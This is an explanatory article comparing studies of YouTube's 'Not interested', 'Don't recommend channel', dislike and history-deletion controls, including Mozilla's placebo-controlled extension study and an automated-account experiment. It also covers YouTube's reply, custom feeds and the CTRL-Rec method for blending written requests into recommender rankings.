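Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran the largest independent test of these controls. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Ricks and McCrosky asked volunteers to install a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. The button looked the same to everyone who had it, but the extension randomly assigned people different versions. One was a placebo that sent YouTube nothing. Each of the others sent one kind of feedback: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the person's history. A further group had no extra button.

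The placebo matters because unwanted recommendations can fade by themselves. If Ruth rejects a wrestling clip in the week of a big match, she will probably see less wrestling a month later even if the button does nothing.

The analysis covers 22,722 people, who received nearly 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022. According to Mozilla's account of its methods, only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, and those people rejected 30,314 in total, or about five each.

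Ricks and McCrosky paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. They counted a recommendation as "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video. Twenty-four research assistants classified 22% of 44,434 pairs as bad, 75% as acceptable and 3% as unclear. Most of these pairs were chosen to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, so bad ones were much more common than among all pairs. Using a model trained on the assistants' judgements, Ricks and McCrosky estimated that about 2.3% of all pairs in the placebo group were bad.

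That figure understates how often a person would notice the problem, because it counts pairs of videos rather than recommendations. If someone has rejected five videos on unrelated subjects, and each new recommendation has an independent 2.3% chance of resembling each of them, about 11% of the recommendations would resemble at least one rejected video.

Among the pairs that the assistants judged, all four signals reduced bad recommendations compared with the placebo:

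| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Mozilla found a substantial reduction of 43% in its experiment, which contradicts the claim in its summary that people are right to feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all. Still, someone who used "Not interested" might well believe it did nothing, because 89 of every 100 similar videos would still appear. Removing a video from history could also disappoint. One participant did this with a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch, but for three months YouTube kept recommending videos about what happened to people who ate or drank other unsuitable things.

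Checking whether two videos come from the same channel avoids the partly subjective judgment of whether they are similar. In the placebo group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected video's channel. "Don't recommend channel" cut this to about 0.1%, according to the report's main chapter, *Meager and inadequate*. That is a reduction of roughly three-quarters, whereas a true block would have removed all such recommendations. Some participants may have caused a channel to reappear by watching it again, though Ricks and McCrosky doubt that this explains every case.

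The extension also made it easier to reject videos. People with the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people who had only YouTube's own controls. This difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. It became significant when Ricks and McCrosky left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. But having the button affects who passes that limit, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the full groups.

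Tubefilter (2022) raises two other concerns: the volunteers chose to install the extension, and Mozilla's Firefox competes with Google's Chrome browser. Random assignment should keep the first problem from biasing the comparison between buttons, though the effects could differ for people who care less about their recommendations. Mozilla's commercial interest is a reason to check its definition of a bad recommendation, which YouTube disputes.

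### Forty rounds of rejection

In August 2022, two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data, Liu, Wu and Resnick tested the same controls with automated accounts for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). They first had each account watch 40 videos on one subject, for up to 30 minutes each. The subjects were the alt-right, atheist criticism of religion, the American political left and the American political right. Each account then repeated a single strategy 40 times to remove the subject from its recommendations.

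Five accounts used each strategy on each subject, and 139 of the 140 finished. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and in the sidebar. They loaded the sidebar from the same video on the unwanted subject each time. Watching the 40 videos raised the subject's share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. The table gives the average change in that share during the removal stage.

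| What the account did | Homepage | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked "Not interested" on recommendations | −88% | −9% |
| Deleted watched videos from its history | −77% | −20% |
| Clicked "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | −2% |
| Disliked videos it had watched | −45% | +24% |
| Watched neutral news | −38% | −1% |
| Disliked recommended videos | −30% | −17% |
| Only refreshed the homepage | +32% | −2% |

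On the homepage, "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" were the only strategies that significantly reduced recommendations on all four subjects. "Not interested" cut alt-right videos from 18% of recommendations to none, but left-wing politics only from 28% to 10%. Each percentage comes from 50 recommendations, so one video changes it by two points. The order of the strategies in the middle of the table could easily change if someone repeated the test.

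After clicks on "Don't recommend channel", the rejected channels supplied at most 2% of homepage recommendations, but other channels on the same subject supplied 16% to 24%. After clicks on "Not interested", the rejected channels disappeared and the other channels supplied at most 10%. "Not interested" therefore seems to have also reduced recommendations from channels on which the account had never used it.

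None of the changes in the sidebar was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because the video playing was about the unwanted subject. Even before the accounts had built up a history, 41% of the recommendations beside the left-wing videos were about left-wing politics. The test can't show whether "Not interested" would keep politics out of the sidebar of a cooking video.

### Why one button scores 11% and 88%

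The two studies' results for "Don't recommend channel" are fairly close, with reductions of 43% and 49%. The unexplained differences are mainly in the results for the other controls, especially "Not interested".

Mozilla compared each button with a placebo, while the 88% comes from comparing the same accounts before and after. This doesn't explain the difference between the results, because the reduction from "Not interested" would be slightly larger, at about 90%, if measured against the accounts that only refreshed the homepage.

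Repetition could explain much more. Suppose that each click on "Not interested" removes 5% of the remaining recommendations on a subject:

reduction after n clicks = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each click removed 5% of the remaining unwanted recommendations, two clicks would remove about 10% and 40 clicks about 87%, close to the results of the two studies. The 5% is invented, and neither study measured the effect of each click. The automated accounts also clicked only when the subject appeared on their homepage, so they may have made fewer than 40 clicks. Still, Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each, not necessarily on the same subject. Repeated clicks on "Don't recommend channel" would add less if the first click has most of the button's effect on a channel.

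Viewing histories differed too. The automated accounts had watched only 40 videos about the unwanted subject, so an account that deleted 40 videos erased almost all the information YouTube had about its viewing. If Ruth deletes one video from a history of several thousand, she changes very little. Mozilla's volunteers also kept using YouTube after they rejected a video, and some may have watched others like it, whereas the automated accounts that clicked "Not interested" watched nothing else during the removal stage.

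Mozilla's figure combines recommendations from the homepage and the sidebar, which would lower it, but not by enough to explain its difference from the automated accounts' results. If half of the recommendations had come from each place, and those results had applied to both, the average reduction would have been about 48%. Mozilla also found the controls only slightly more effective on the homepage than in the sidebar.

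Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Liu, Wu and Resnick classified whole channels by subject and counted how many recommendations came from them. Mozilla looked for videos that resembled one rejected video, using a sample chosen to include many likely matches. A subject could therefore appear less often on the page even if the few remaining videos closely resembled the rejected one.

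Repetition and short histories probably account for most of the gap between 11% and 88%. Researchers could test this by giving accounts long, mixed histories and recording their recommendations after one, five and 40 clicks. Until then, 11% is the better guide to what an ordinary viewer can expect from occasional use, though a determined viewer might achieve 88% on the homepage.

### Who knows about the buttons

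Liu, Wu and Resnick also recruited 300 American adults who had used YouTube, of whom 274 passed the survey's attention checks. They adjusted the answers to match the age and gender of adult YouTube users in the United States.

| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Effectiveness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
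| Delete from history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The usage figures cover only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations. The ratings come only from those who had used it for this purpose.

People gave the best-known control the lowest rating and the least-known the highest. They also rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which matches Mozilla's results better than those from the automated accounts. That would make sense if few people reject the same subject dozens of times. But people can also notice that a channel has disappeared more easily than that a subject has become less common, so the ratings may partly reflect how noticeable each control's effects are.

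### YouTube's reply

YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez responded that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers, Deccan Herald reported. YouTube also said its own surveys showed that users were generally satisfied with their recommendations. According to Mezha.Media, which cites The Verge, Hernandez said that "Not interested" removes a particular video and "Don't recommend channel" stops recommendations of that channel. On this view, many of the recommendations Mozilla counted as bad weren't failures. For example, Ruth rejected one wrestling clip, and YouTube stopped showing her that clip.

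The objection has some merit. One of Mozilla's examples of a bad recommendation is a Tucker Carlson clip from Fox News, shown to someone who had rejected a different Carlson clip. That person may have disliked the rejected clip's subject rather than Carlson. Ricks and McCrosky concede that rejecting one video needn't remove a whole topic.

But YouTube promises more on its current help pages than Hernandez describes. It says that "Not interested" helps the system decide what to avoid in future, and that removing a video from history may reduce similar recommendations. Results from the automated accounts also suggest that "Not interested" can affect much more than one video. And the argument about topics doesn't explain why rejected channels sometimes came back.

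Liu, Wu and Resnick share the concern about echo chambers, which is reasonable for politics but a much weaker reason to show someone more wrestling or gruesome medical stories. YouTube could ask whether the viewer wants to reject the video, the channel or the subject instead of guessing.

### Asking for videos in words

These buttons work only after YouTube has recommended something unwanted. Ruth also can't use them to ask for what she does want, such as Spanish lessons. In 2025 YouTube began testing a way to ask for videos in ordinary language. BGR's *YouTube Might Let You Customize Your Home Page* describes a version in which people typed a prompt to change their existing homepage recommendations.

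In May 2026, YouTube launched custom feeds as an experiment, with each one separate from the normal feed and shown beside it, according to PPC Land. The company announced them as a full feature in September (Keverenge, 2026, *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*). By late October, people could save up to three custom feeds, or eight with a Premium subscription (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). The feeds are available only in English and only to signed-in viewers in the United States, and a prompt expires after 30 days without use.

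With a custom feed, Ruth could ask for beginners' Spanish lessons under 20 minutes and find new ones each evening without searching. But the feed would help only when she opened it, and her ordinary homepage would still be full of axe videos. YouTube says that videos watched in a custom feed are added to the normal watch history and may influence the homepage, so the lessons could eventually appear there too. One early user complained that the feed ignored their history and suggested irrelevant videos. YouTube says it is monitoring how custom feeds affect views, watch time and revenue.

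Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a way to combine written requests with an ordinary recommender:

score = usual score + w × predicted match with the request

The usual score represents revealed preference, the match represents stated preference, and the weight w controls how much the request counts. In practice, Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking items separately on each measure and then combining the ranks.

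The difficulty is predicting the match quickly. A language model could judge every item against a request, but a platform with a billion videos would need a billion judgements each time someone typed something. Carroll and colleagues instead had a language model judge films against simulated requests, and used 220,000 of these examples to train a faster system. It converts each request and each film into a list of numbers, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results. As an invented example with two numbers per list, suppose a request becomes (0.9, 0.1), film A is (0.8, 0.3) and film B is (0.2, 0.9):

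film A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

film B: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

Film A is the better match. The platform can calculate the films' numbers in advance, so a new request needs only one run of the language model. This makes it practical to use the request to find candidates as well as to rank them. On YouTube, a request could bring in Spanish lessons that the ranking model would otherwise never score.

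Carroll and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation. They picked pairs of people from a film-rating dataset and used genre and decade filters to try to make one person's recommendations resemble the other's. Adding written requests closed 30% to 45% of the gap that the filters had left.

They then tested it with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight with the filters plus written requests, in varying order. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

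| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not statistically significant, but the others were. The ratings could partly reflect the novelty of typing a request. Letterboxd users also probably know more about films than most people, so they may be better at describing what they want. Films suit this method because the language model's training data probably covers most of them, whereas a new YouTube video may have little more than a title and a transcript.

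*CTRL-Rec* reports no loss of engagement, but it measured engagement only by how often people clicked "Interested", which takes a second and did not require them to watch the films. The study did not record viewing time or return visits, and a trial with 19 people could easily miss a loss large enough to worry a company. The effect on engagement at a video platform is therefore still unknown.

That tradeoff could determine how much influence requests have. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually choose their ranking weights by experiment, and suggest that viewers could set w themselves. If a platform chose w only to maximise watch time, Ruth's request for Spanish lessons would count for less whenever axe videos kept her watching longer.
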